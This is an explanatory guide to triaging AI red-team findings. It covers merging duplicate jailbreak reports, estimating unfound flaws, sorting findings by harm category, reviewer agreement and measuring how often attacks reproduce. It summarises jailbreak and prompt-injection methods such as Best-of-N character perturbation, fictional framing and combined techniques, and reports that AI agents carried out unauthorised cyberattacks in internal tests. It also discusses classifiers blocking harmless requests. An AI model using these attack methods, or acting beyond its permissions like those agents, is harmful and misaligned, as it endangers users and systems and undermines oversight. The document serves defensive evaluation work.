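A team can also compare findings using a fixed list of attack techniques. MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks, released one in February 2026, which Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They classify each attack by how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the harm that follows, and every prompt must go into exactly one of the narrowest categories. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, who built another taxonomy of jailbreaks in *Guarding the Guardrails*, criticise some existing lists for emphasising types of risk over techniques.

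Suppose the library clusters its transcripts by result and then labels each one by technique. The leaked endings split into 23 that used a claimed job and seven that used chapter summaries, while the loan disclosure stays separate. Two findings are candidates for merging only if both the technique and the result match. This gives three groups, as many as there are causes. In other cases, two techniques will exploit the same weakness, and somebody will have to merge those groups by hand.

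A fixed list also makes comparisons over time easier. Clusters can shift whenever someone adds transcripts or changes k, so "cluster 12" may mean something different next month.

The rule of one category per prompt prevents double counting, but it can fit real attacks poorly. Dziemian and colleagues found an average of four strategies per attempt. Putting such an attack in one category discards information, but if it is counted in all four, the category totals add up to more than the number of attacks.

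The MLCommons list also covers only single-turn attacks. It excludes indirect prompt injection and attacks that depend mainly on social engineering, meaning manipulation that also works on people. The library's chapter summaries take several turns, so the list doesn't cover them, and it might not cover the claimed job either. A team can add its own categories, but should write down the rule for each one so that two reviewers would choose the same category.

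### Merging too much and too little

The more dangerous mistake is to merge a rare, severe finding into a common, mild one. Suppose a cluster titled "reveals endings" has 500 transcripts, and one of them also exposes a borrower's name. A reviewer who reads ten at random has a 2% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 50 has a 10% chance. The exposed name also barely changes the cluster's average severity. If that transcript scores 5 out of 5 and the others score 2, the average is 2.006.

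Clustering software can easily group a distinct flaw with others. K-means assigns every transcript to a cluster, however unusual, and a title written from a sample of that cluster will probably not mention the exception. Other algorithms can leave unusual transcripts out, but they may require a minimum cluster size. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, the minimum was 15, so a flaw with 14 transcripts could not have its own cluster.

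Clio's standard settings would be even worse for this purpose, because they discard small clusters to protect users' privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy protections, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one small enough to remove. Anthropic turns this filter off when it uses Clio for safety work, but Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

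To reduce the risk, the team can set aside anything a tester or grader marks as severe before clustering the rest. It can also rank each cluster by its most severe finding instead of its average severity, and have people read the transcripts farthest from the cluster's centre as well as a random sample. These precautions can still fail because graders miss things too.

Reporting one flaw as several wastes reviewers' time and makes the red team look more productive than it was. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report that their system found 47 validated vulnerabilities in an open model, compared with 12 for human experts with the same number of queries. They recognise that variants of one jailbreak can inflate the raw count, and their system discards redundant prompts during the search.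 But the comparison is fair only if both sets of findings were merged by the same rule, because two systems that define duplicates differently could report very different totals for the same findings.

When a team is unsure whether two findings are the same flaw, it should probably lean towards splitting them, because an unnecessary split wastes hours but a bad merge can hide a privacy breach. It should also keep every transcript attached to its group so that a later reviewer can undo a merge.

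### What duplicates reveal about flaws still unfound

Duplicates also help a red team estimate how much it has missed. Testers who keep reporting the same few problems may have found nearly everything their methods can find, but if most reports describe something new, many flaws probably remain.

The Good-Turing estimate puts a number on this. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. The estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations:

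chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / all findings

If a red team has 1,000 valid findings, duplicates included, and 40 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next finding is a new kind is 40 / 1,000, or 4%. This works because any of the findings, had it arrived last, would have been a new kind only if no other finding matched it, which is true of 40 of the 1,000.

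Software testers already use the estimate to decide when to stop. *STADS* (2018) gives an example in which the chance that the next test input would reveal something new fell from about 7 in a million after 12 hours to about 0.8 in a million after a full day. At that point, a tester could reasonably decide that another day of testing wasn't worthwhile.

The 4% is the probability that the next finding will be a new kind of flaw, not a count of the kinds that remain. It could come from one undiscovered kind that turns up in 4% of findings, or from 400 kinds that each turn up in 0.01%. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the next new kind could be harmless or the worst flaw in the product.

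It is also less precise than it looks. A guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) says that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error for N independent observations is no more than:

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N)

For 1,000 findings and 95% confidence, this comes to about 16 percentage points, so the guarantee only places the true figure between zero and about 20%. The error is usually much smaller, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

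With few findings, one decision about merging can change the estimate a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers form six groups, three of which have a single member, so the estimate is 3 / 15, or 20%. Merging one of those single answers into the largest group would lower the estimate to 13%. Splitting one of the two-member groups instead would raise it to 33%.

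The rule for deciding whether two findings are the same flaw matters at any scale. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that leaving paraphrases unmerged inflates the number of kinds seen once, so it treats its novelty estimates as upper bounds. If a team deletes all its duplicates and keeps one example of each kind, every kind appears once and the Good-Turing estimate of novelty is 100%, no matter how thorough the search was. A team that uses Good-Turing therefore has to record how many times each kind appeared before deleting duplicates.

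The estimate also assumes that the next finding comes from the same search as the earlier ones. This is rarely true in red teaming, because people who find a working attack tend to reuse it. Suppose that, after the first 1,000 findings, one tester submits another 1,000 from a single template that is already on file. There are still 40 kinds seen once, but now out of 2,000 findings, so the estimate halves to 2% even though the team has learned nothing about what remains. Dziemian and colleagues found that some participants had made many attempts with one strategy, but left the data unchanged because the right way to remove such duplicates was unclear.

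Automated attackers that learn from their successes have the same problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* examines software testing tools that build new inputs from earlier inputs that reached new code. Estimators designed for non-adaptive tools substantially underestimated the remaining risk, so an engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

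Changes to the rules can push the estimate the other way. In the second phase of the contest behind *LLMail-Inject*, the organisers blocked close paraphrases of attacks from the first phase. Participants had to try different attacks, so an estimate from the first phase would have poorly predicted how many new kinds of attack the second would produce.

One partial solution is to keep part of the search fixed, with the same instructions, the same target and no sharing of results between attackers, and to calculate the estimate from that part alone. A result of 4% would then describe what this fixed search is likely to find next. Attackers outside the company can still try attacks that it does not cover.

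## Sorting findings by type of harm

The library's team now has three separate findings and must decide who should handle each one. A harm label settles most of that, because it determines which policy the reply has to meet, which expert reads it, which severity scale applies and which team fixes the problem.

A small change in a model's reply can change a finding's type of harm, classifier coverage, reviewer and severity scale. Suppose a tester gets a model to write an email that tricks people into paying a false invoice. Anthropic treats this as fraud, which the cyber classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model don't cover. If the same email delivers malicious software, it becomes a prohibited cyber use. A fraud specialist should review the invoice email, while the malware email needs a reviewer who can tell whether the attachment would run. Only the malware email falls under Anthropic's severity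 scale for cyber jailbreaks.

The label can also determine whether the attack counts as a success. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLCommons safety benchmark with a different test for each of its 12 hazard categories. For medical advice, reviewers look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. For defamation, they have to check the facts, because the category covers only claims that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A reply that falsely accuses a named surgeon of killing patients, then recommends consulting a professional before booking, would pass the medical advice test but fail the defamation test.

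### Harm, technique, safeguard and victim

People can easily confuse the type of harm with the attacker's technique, the safeguard that failed or the person who gets hurt. These invented findings show how the four can vary separately.

| Finding | Type of harm | Technique | Safeguard that failed | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A borrower's name, given to a false proofreader | Privacy | Claimed job | None, because nobody had limited access to the loans | The borrower |
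| A scam email, written as part of a story | Fraud | Fictional framing | Refusal training | Whoever receives the email |
| An extreme fasting plan, given to an anxious teenager | Self-harm | None | Refusal training | The user |

The scam email and the fasting plan got past the same safeguard, but a fraud specialist would be a poor judge of the fasting plan.

MLCommons separates technique from harm by measuring how much worse a model scores under jailbreak attack than in ordinary safety testing. It calls this difference the Resilience Gap, and all 39 models it tested scored worse under attack. A harm label therefore doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work.

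A block does not prove that a request was harmful, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that running into one of its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation. The opposite case matters more to a red team, because a request that gets past a safeguard may also have been harmless.

The appropriate remedy depends partly on who is harmed. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons president Peter Mattson describes product safety as covering both hazards from users and hazards to users. Suspending the account is a sensible response to a user who sends scam emails, but it would punish the victim in the case of the teenager with the fasting plan.

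### A shared list and a developer's list

AILuminate sorts its 12 hazard categories into three groups. Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy. Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which can be harmless in one product and unacceptable in another. An operator can leave out a contextual category that doesn't apply to its product.

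A developer's working list can look very different. According to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers misuse in seven areas. The matches below are approximate.

| Area in Anthropic's report | Closest AILuminate category |
|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Nonviolent crimes |
| Scams and fraud | Nonviolent crimes |
| Biological misuse | Indiscriminate weapons |
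| Conventional weapons development | Indiscriminate weapons for cluster bombs, nonviolent crimes for illegal firearms |
| Surveillance | Privacy, in part |
| Influence operations | No clear match |
| Distillation (copying a model's capabilities into another model) | Possibly intellectual property |

MLCommons wants its list to be a minimum standard that any chatbot maker can use, while Anthropic's report describes notable attacks on one company's models and is not a full list of what the company forbids. Either list would be awkward to use alone for sorting findings. AILuminate puts hacking in the same category as vandalism and money laundering, so the label "nonviolent crimes" barely narrows down who should read a transcript. Anthropic's seven areas have no obvious place for the fasting plan or the slandered surgeon.

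A team could reasonably use a shared list of harm types for public reports and a more detailed one for assigning work. It should not use either list to rate severity. Ghosh and colleagues built their taxonomy to classify hazardous content, not to assess the risk of actual harm, and a single category can include both a petty scam and arson.

### Anthropic's four classes of cyber use

Cybersecurity findings need finer classes because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cyber uses of Fable 5 by how much they help each side.

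| Class | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a vulnerability | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing a vulnerability that someone has already identified | Allow |

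Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. High-risk uses are part of ordinary professional security testing, and whether they are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission.

The classes can be hard to tell apart. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it (taking it apart to learn how it works) is benign. If a user pastes in a malicious program and asks why it crashes, the transcript could belong to either class. A reviewer would have to check whether the reply explains the program or repairs it.

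On at least some models, whether an output counts as a finding also depends on who asked for it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered verified security professionals three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access adds exploit development, and Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids. An exploit written for an unverified user is a finding, but a customer with Red Team Access may be entitled to the same exploit. Extortion and denial-of-service attacks remain prohibited at every level, so ransomware for extortion is a finding whoever asked for it.

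### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid a block. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In an invented example, 1,000 security requests include 20 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 17 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 19 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The wide margin therefore stops two more harmful requests but also blocks 250 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two harmful requests could have led to.

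Anthropic later changed its biology classifiers for Fable 5 so that they would block many fewer benign requests. For Fable 5.1, it kept a wide safety margin for cyber requests but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

The margin complicates triage because if a tester gets an answer to one of the 250 extra harmless requests, the classifier has failed at its assigned task but the answer is benign. The team should record the failed safeguard and the harmless content separately, then try the same method on requests from the more dangerous classes and change the harm label if it works.

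### Vulnerability finding

Under Anthropic's scheme, finding a software vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if other models or tools already can. The rating therefore depends on information that isn't in the transcript.

The scheme was simpler in April 2026. *Section 3*, an online summary of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists vulnerability detection as "dual use", without that division. The newer rule depends on the baseline, as the Log4Shell ratings do, so a finding can now change class when a rival company releases a model. A record that gives only the label will soon be hard to interpret, so it should also include the date and the models the team used for comparison.

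The severity of a finding can depend heavily on whether other models can do the same thing. Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

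That conclusion fits the vulnerabilities better than the demonstration. Exploit development is on the high-risk list, and unlike vulnerability finding, it has no exception for work that other models can do. The comparison is a good reason to rate the demonstration as less severe, but a weaker reason to put it in a different class.

Anthropic has since also used a rule that is easier to apply. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form programmers write, but not in compiled binaries, the form computers run. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to do this in source code. A grader can see which form a user supplied, but would need extra tests to learn what other models can find. The rule is crude, though, because attackers can also read the source code of open-source software.

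### Leaks, rogue agents and double harms

Organisations label leaked system prompts differently. Anthropic considers such leaks out of scope, while the documentation for ai-blackteam, a small red-teaming tool, files them under the MLCommons privacy category. AILuminate defines that category as covering sensitive personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. A library's system prompt that only tells the model to be polite and recommend crime novels wouldn't qualify. If the prompt also contained a password for the lending database, the leak would be serious, so the label should depend on what leaked.

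"Out of scope" is ambiguous. Anthropic's list of topics that its cyber classifiers don't cover includes fraud, cheating in games and solving captchas. Other classifiers handle some of these topics, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. A triage record should show whether an out-of-scope finding belongs to another team or needs no action.

An agent's unauthorised action usually needs two labels, one as a security incident and one as evidence about how the model behaves. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low".

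Each label leads to a different fix. A security engineer can close the network route that the agent used, but the model may try another. If researchers instead train the model not to attack systems without permission, the route stays open to anyone else who finds it. Microsoft likewise separates security issues from content issues in AI products, though an agent's action may not fit neatly into either category.

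Some outputs contain two harms, like the library transcript that revealed both an ending and a borrower's name. AILuminate reviewers judge only whether a reply is unacceptable under any category. That is enough to score a benchmark, but not to decide who should fix the problem. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which studies text in Singlish, Singapore's variety of English, uses a more suitable method. Its graders answer yes or no for each of six harm categories, so a text can have several labels or none.

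*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) proposes labeling the user's intent and the content separately, which gives more detail than a single label. If someone asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the conversation has harassing intent but no harassing content. A summary of an abusive forum thread may contain harassing content even if the user who asked for it meant no harm. In red teaming, nearly every attacker has harmful intent by design, so the content label will usually be more useful for sorting findings.

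### How often reviewers agree

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the category. Berlin and Swanda, of Cisco, had three people and three language models use the same detailed rulebooks to label the intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. The table shows the share of conversations on which the three raters did not all agree.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
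|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

Nonviolent crime is the hardest category to assign because it ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. When the human majority and the model majority disagreed, people had often picked only a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, although more than one label could apply. They had also flagged things that merely sounded harmful, such as death threats with no identifiable target.

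The wording of a category affects the label at least as much as the choice of rater does. When one model labelled the HarmBench conversations for nonviolent crime under different definitions, the labels from any two definitions differed on 21% to 59% of the conversations.

Longer definitions reduced disagreement in a second test, on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Two leading models disagreed about harassing content in 47 of every 1,000 conversations when they had a one-paragraph definition, and in 1.5 when they had the full rulebook, which has more than 300 lines on harassment. Some of the drop may come from the rulebook's many exclusions, since two models that flag very little will rarely disagree.

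Agreement can be lower when the list of labels is long. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked the labels that a language model had chosen, from a list of 59, for 60 Reddit posts about AI harms. They agreed 71.7% of the time on whether all, some or none of a post's labels were correct. Reddit posts are often vague, so agreement might be higher for red-team transcripts, but a team with dozens of categories will probably still disagree about many of its findings.

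### Findings that fit no category

Every list of harm types leaves something out. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that version 1.1 excludes hazards that emerge only over a longer context or repeated interactions, such as bias. This limit is sensible for a benchmark that tests single exchanges, but a red team that borrowed its categories would still need one for findings such as a chatbot recommending worse books to some groups of readers.

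Teams can also adopt a list of harm categories without noticing, because it comes with their software. Berlin and Swanda point out that two popular red-teaming tools, Promptfoo and Garak, include HarmBench material, and that HarmBench has no published rules for where its seven categories begin and end. A finding may seem impossible to classify only because of the list that the tool supplied.

Ghosh and colleagues tell reviewers to flag truly borderline replies for further review. Berlin and Swanda use such cases to improve the rules. When a new kind of attack falls between categories, a person decides how to treat it. A language model then drafts a rule change and checks it against the other rulebooks, and the person accepts or rejects the draft. The team then reruns the same test cases to check whether the change caused new errors. In their own tests, Berlin and Swanda found more than 15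 disagreements about an assistant abusing its user, a situation the harassment rulebook had not settled.

Until a rule covers the finding, it needs an "unclassified" label and a named owner. The owner should obtain a provisional severity rating for it immediately, because a new type of harm can be urgent before anyone agrees what to call it. When the team adds a category, it should also search its older findings, since earlier reviewers may have filed the same problem under the closest label.

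## Measuring how reliably a finding can be reproduced

Whoever takes over the loan disclosure finding will want to reproduce it. The library's testers repeated the attack 20 times, and the chatbot named the borrower twice. At that rate, someone who tries the attack five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then close the ticket.

Reproducibility is how often an attack gives the same kind of result when someone repeats it under stated conditions. A rate of "two in 20" therefore means little without a description of what the testers held constant.

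### Why the same prompt fails and then works

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, usually picking each piece partly at random from the likely options. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. When it is near zero, the same prompt mostly gets the same reply.

Two testers who type the same words may send the model different text, because many products add a hidden system prompt that can include the date or notes from earlier chats. The developer may also have replaced the model without changing its name. An agent's surroundings can change too, for example when someone edits a web page it reads or a tool starts returning errors.

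Safeguards outside the model can also give inconsistent results. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, sent 360 harmful requests to four models, ten times each, without any jailbreak. The providers' systems sometimes blocked a request in one run and let it through in another. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to seven of 36 technical questions about radiological and nuclear threats at least once in the ten runs, so an attacker could have succeeded by asking again.

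### What a report has to record

A second person needs enough detail to repeat the attempt, and to work out what changed if it fails.

| | Chat | Agent run (in addition) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every message in order, with any files and earlier turns | The task, and copies of the pages, emails and files the agent read |
| Target | Model version, product or API, date and time, system prompt if known | Tools, their versions and the agent's permissions |
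| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, output limit, memory on or off | Step limit, and which actions needed approval |
| Result | Full reply, and whether the model or an outside filter refused | Every tool call and its result, and what changed in files or accounts |
| Count | All attempts, including failures, and the test for success | The starting state, and whether the tester restored it before each run |

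A single missing setting can make a result impossible to interpret. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that switching on reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco used the same prompts and testing software for both versions. Someone who tried to reproduce a finding in the wrong mode could easily conclude that the developer had fixed the vulnerability.

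Failed attempts are easy to leave out, since testers naturally save the transcript that worked. Without them, nobody can calculate a rate.

For an agent, the team should ideally repeat the attack on saved copies of the original pages, to test whether the agent still has the flaw, and on the live pages, to test whether an attacker could exploit it now.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attack has the same chance p of success on every attempt, and no attempt affects another, then:

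chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

The same formula shows how little a clean test can prove. Suppose a team runs an attack 100 times and it never works. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the team sets the chance of 100 failures to 5%:

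(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The last column of the table gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out each rate at 95% confidence.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
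| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

After repairing the loan disclosure, the library should therefore run the attack at least 29 times, and more if the original rate was below 10%. It may well have been lower, because two successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 30%. This range comes from the Wilson interval, a standard method that Timm and colleagues also use for their counts.

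### When attempts are not independent

Real attacks often have a lower success rate over many attempts than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark published in November 2025. Strong attacks broke through Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

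One explanation is that 4.7% is an average over cases of very different difficulty. Suppose that 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of breaking on each attempt, and that the other 37% never break. The average success rate would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, very close to what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures could also fit, but the example shows why putting an average rate into the formula is not a reliable way to forecast.

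*Best-of-N jailbreaking* became the best-known study of this growth. The attack makes random changes to the characters of a harmful prompt and keeps sampling until one version works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a sets how hard the model is to break on the first attempt, and b sets how quickly the success rate rises with more attempts. With invented values of a = 3 and b = 0.3, the success rate is 5% after one attempt, 22% after ten, 47% after 100 and 69% after 1,000. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the rate would pass 99% by the hundredth attempt. The researchers used the curve to forecast the success rate for the full number of samples from only a tenth of them. This would help a team that could run 1,000 attempts but worried about attackers who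 could make 10,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, and notes that averaging different success rates is known to produce similar curves. If so, forecasts could be wrong outside the measured range. A red team can partly avoid this problem by reporting a separate rate for each request.

Attempts can also fail to be independent because they are identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeats differ only if the attacker varies the prompt or if the model or its defences behave randomly. It recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median result was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt gave a new reply.

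### Reliable, universal, transferable and easy to find

A reproducible attack may not be universal. Asking the library's chatbot for chapter summaries worked 20 times out of 20, but perhaps on only one novel. The attack would be universal if it worked on most novels, and would transfer if it also worked on a bookshop's chatbot that used another model. None of these properties measures how easily someone would think of asking for summaries.

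*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, for some models, the time experts at the UK AI Security Institute took to find a working jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. These times measure discovery, and once someone has found a jailbreak, the next person may need only seconds to paste it in. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale scores ease of discovery separately, according to Tom's Hardware.

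An attack that transfers between models can succeed more often on some than on others. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes one attack from Gray Swan's 2025 challenge that worked 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A report that called the attack "reproducible" without naming the model would be hard to check.

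### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

The leaderboard that FAR.AI published in July 2026 mainly measures universality and ease of discovery. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, 21 add something such as a persona, 17 transform the text or turn it into other media, and six are follow-up messages. The techniques can form over 100 million combinations, so the team tested 1,000 random ones and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

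Each combination went through three rounds, separately for every model and for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The first round used eight harmful requests per domain and the second used 24 new ones, and a combination had to work on at least half of them to advance. The last round used all 72 requests in the domain, and a combination that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak. For an attempt to count as working, three automated graders had to agree that the reply was compliant, relevant and detailed enough.

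The short first round saves a lot of money and screens out few reliable attacks. If the outcomes of requests are independent, an attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first round.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-built | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
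| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model.

The costs of $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it produced. This average can't be calculated when the search finds no jailbreaks, so the $14,200 comes from the rule of three. Finding no successes among 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true rate as high as about three in 1,000, and an attacker facing that rate would test about 330 combinations on average. The real cost could be much higher, or infinite if no such jailbreak exists. A lucky attacker could also pay less, since a rate of three in 1,000 gives a 26% chance of finding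 a jailbreak within the first 100 combinations.

The claimed gap of more than a hundredfold is between Grok's average and that lower bound. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it is universal. This calculation corrects for near-duplicates and uses 103 samples for confirmation, enough to reliably distinguish attacks that work 75% of the time from those that work 85% of the time. The median-domain cost is then $164 for Grok 4.5 and $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the gap for Grok is at least 87-fold. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

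FAR.AI's announcement overstates one result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. In the full results, an attack had to be universal in only one domain to count, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

Grading errors might have hidden some universal biology jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of the verdicts found that the graders had missed a third of the successful biology attacks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test. Still, the expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, so passing the test was possible. A more likely explanation is that outside filters blocked at least 80% of plain biology requests on all four models.

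The 75% figure also doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds when the same request is repeated. An attack could reach 75% by working every time on three quarters of the requests and never on the rest, or by working three times in four on every request. Retrying a failed request would help an attacker only in the second case.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and they say that a model with no universal jailbreaks in these tests is not necessarily secure.

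### Gray Swan's chance of a break

Gray Swan reports several of its tracker's results as the chance of a break within a stated number of attempts, which is one for requests about chemical and biological weapons. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of a break on the chemical benchmark and 2.9% on the biological one, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

The test for indirect prompt injection uses 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the attacks are all different, so the result depends on their variety as well as on how reliably each one works.

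A success rate is more useful when the number of attempts is reported with it, but readers still can't safely compare a rate for one attempt with a rate for 15. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally strong, the published rate of 2.3% would correspond to about 0.16% per attack, and the most vulnerable model's 94.3% to about 17%. The per-attack rates would then differ by a factor of about 110, while the published rates differ by a factor of 41.

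The tracker's public competitions use another measure, breaks per attempt. In the November 2026 challenge, participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants achieved a break. Many of the others may have given up early, but skill and the choice of target probably mattered too.

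### Should a bounty programme require a minimum rate?

Some bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, set a minimum reproduction rate. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, requires prompt injections that hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that issues must be "consistently reproducible". The programme excludes jailbreaks.

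OpenAI has run separate bounties for universal biological jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its safety questions from a clean chat, and its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar ten-question challenge. These challenges also indirectly test reliability, because a prompt that works 90% of the time on each question has only a 35% chance of clearing all ten in one pass, if the questions are independent.

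A 50% reproduction threshold means reports take far fewer runs to check. A flaw that appears half the time has a 97% chance of showing up at least once in five runs, while one that appears 2% of the time needs 149 runs for a similar chance. The threshold also discourages people from running a prompt thousands of times and reporting the one strange reply.

A catastrophic finding should not fail a reproducibility threshold just because the attack rarely works. At the library, a 50% threshold would keep both spoiler findings and exclude the loan disclosure. An attacker who emails malicious instructions to 10,000 people's agents needs only a 1% success rate to hijack about 100 of them, and the failed attempts may do the attacker no harm.

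A low success rate gives more protection when the attacker can't tell which responses are correct. Someone who asks for a dangerous procedure 100 times and gets two correct answers and 98 plausible wrong ones may not know which to follow, whereas someone who wants a password can try each answer.

OpenAI's rules partly allow for this. The 50% figure applies only to hijacked agents, and reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm". A programme could go further and accept a much lower rate for severe harms if the finder submits every attempt, including failures. Two successes in 100 logged runs would then be enough for the programme to replay the attack about 150 times. If none of the replays worked, the team could reasonably lower its estimate of the attack's success rate, but it would have no reason to lower the severity.

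## Judging whether an output gives an attacker real help

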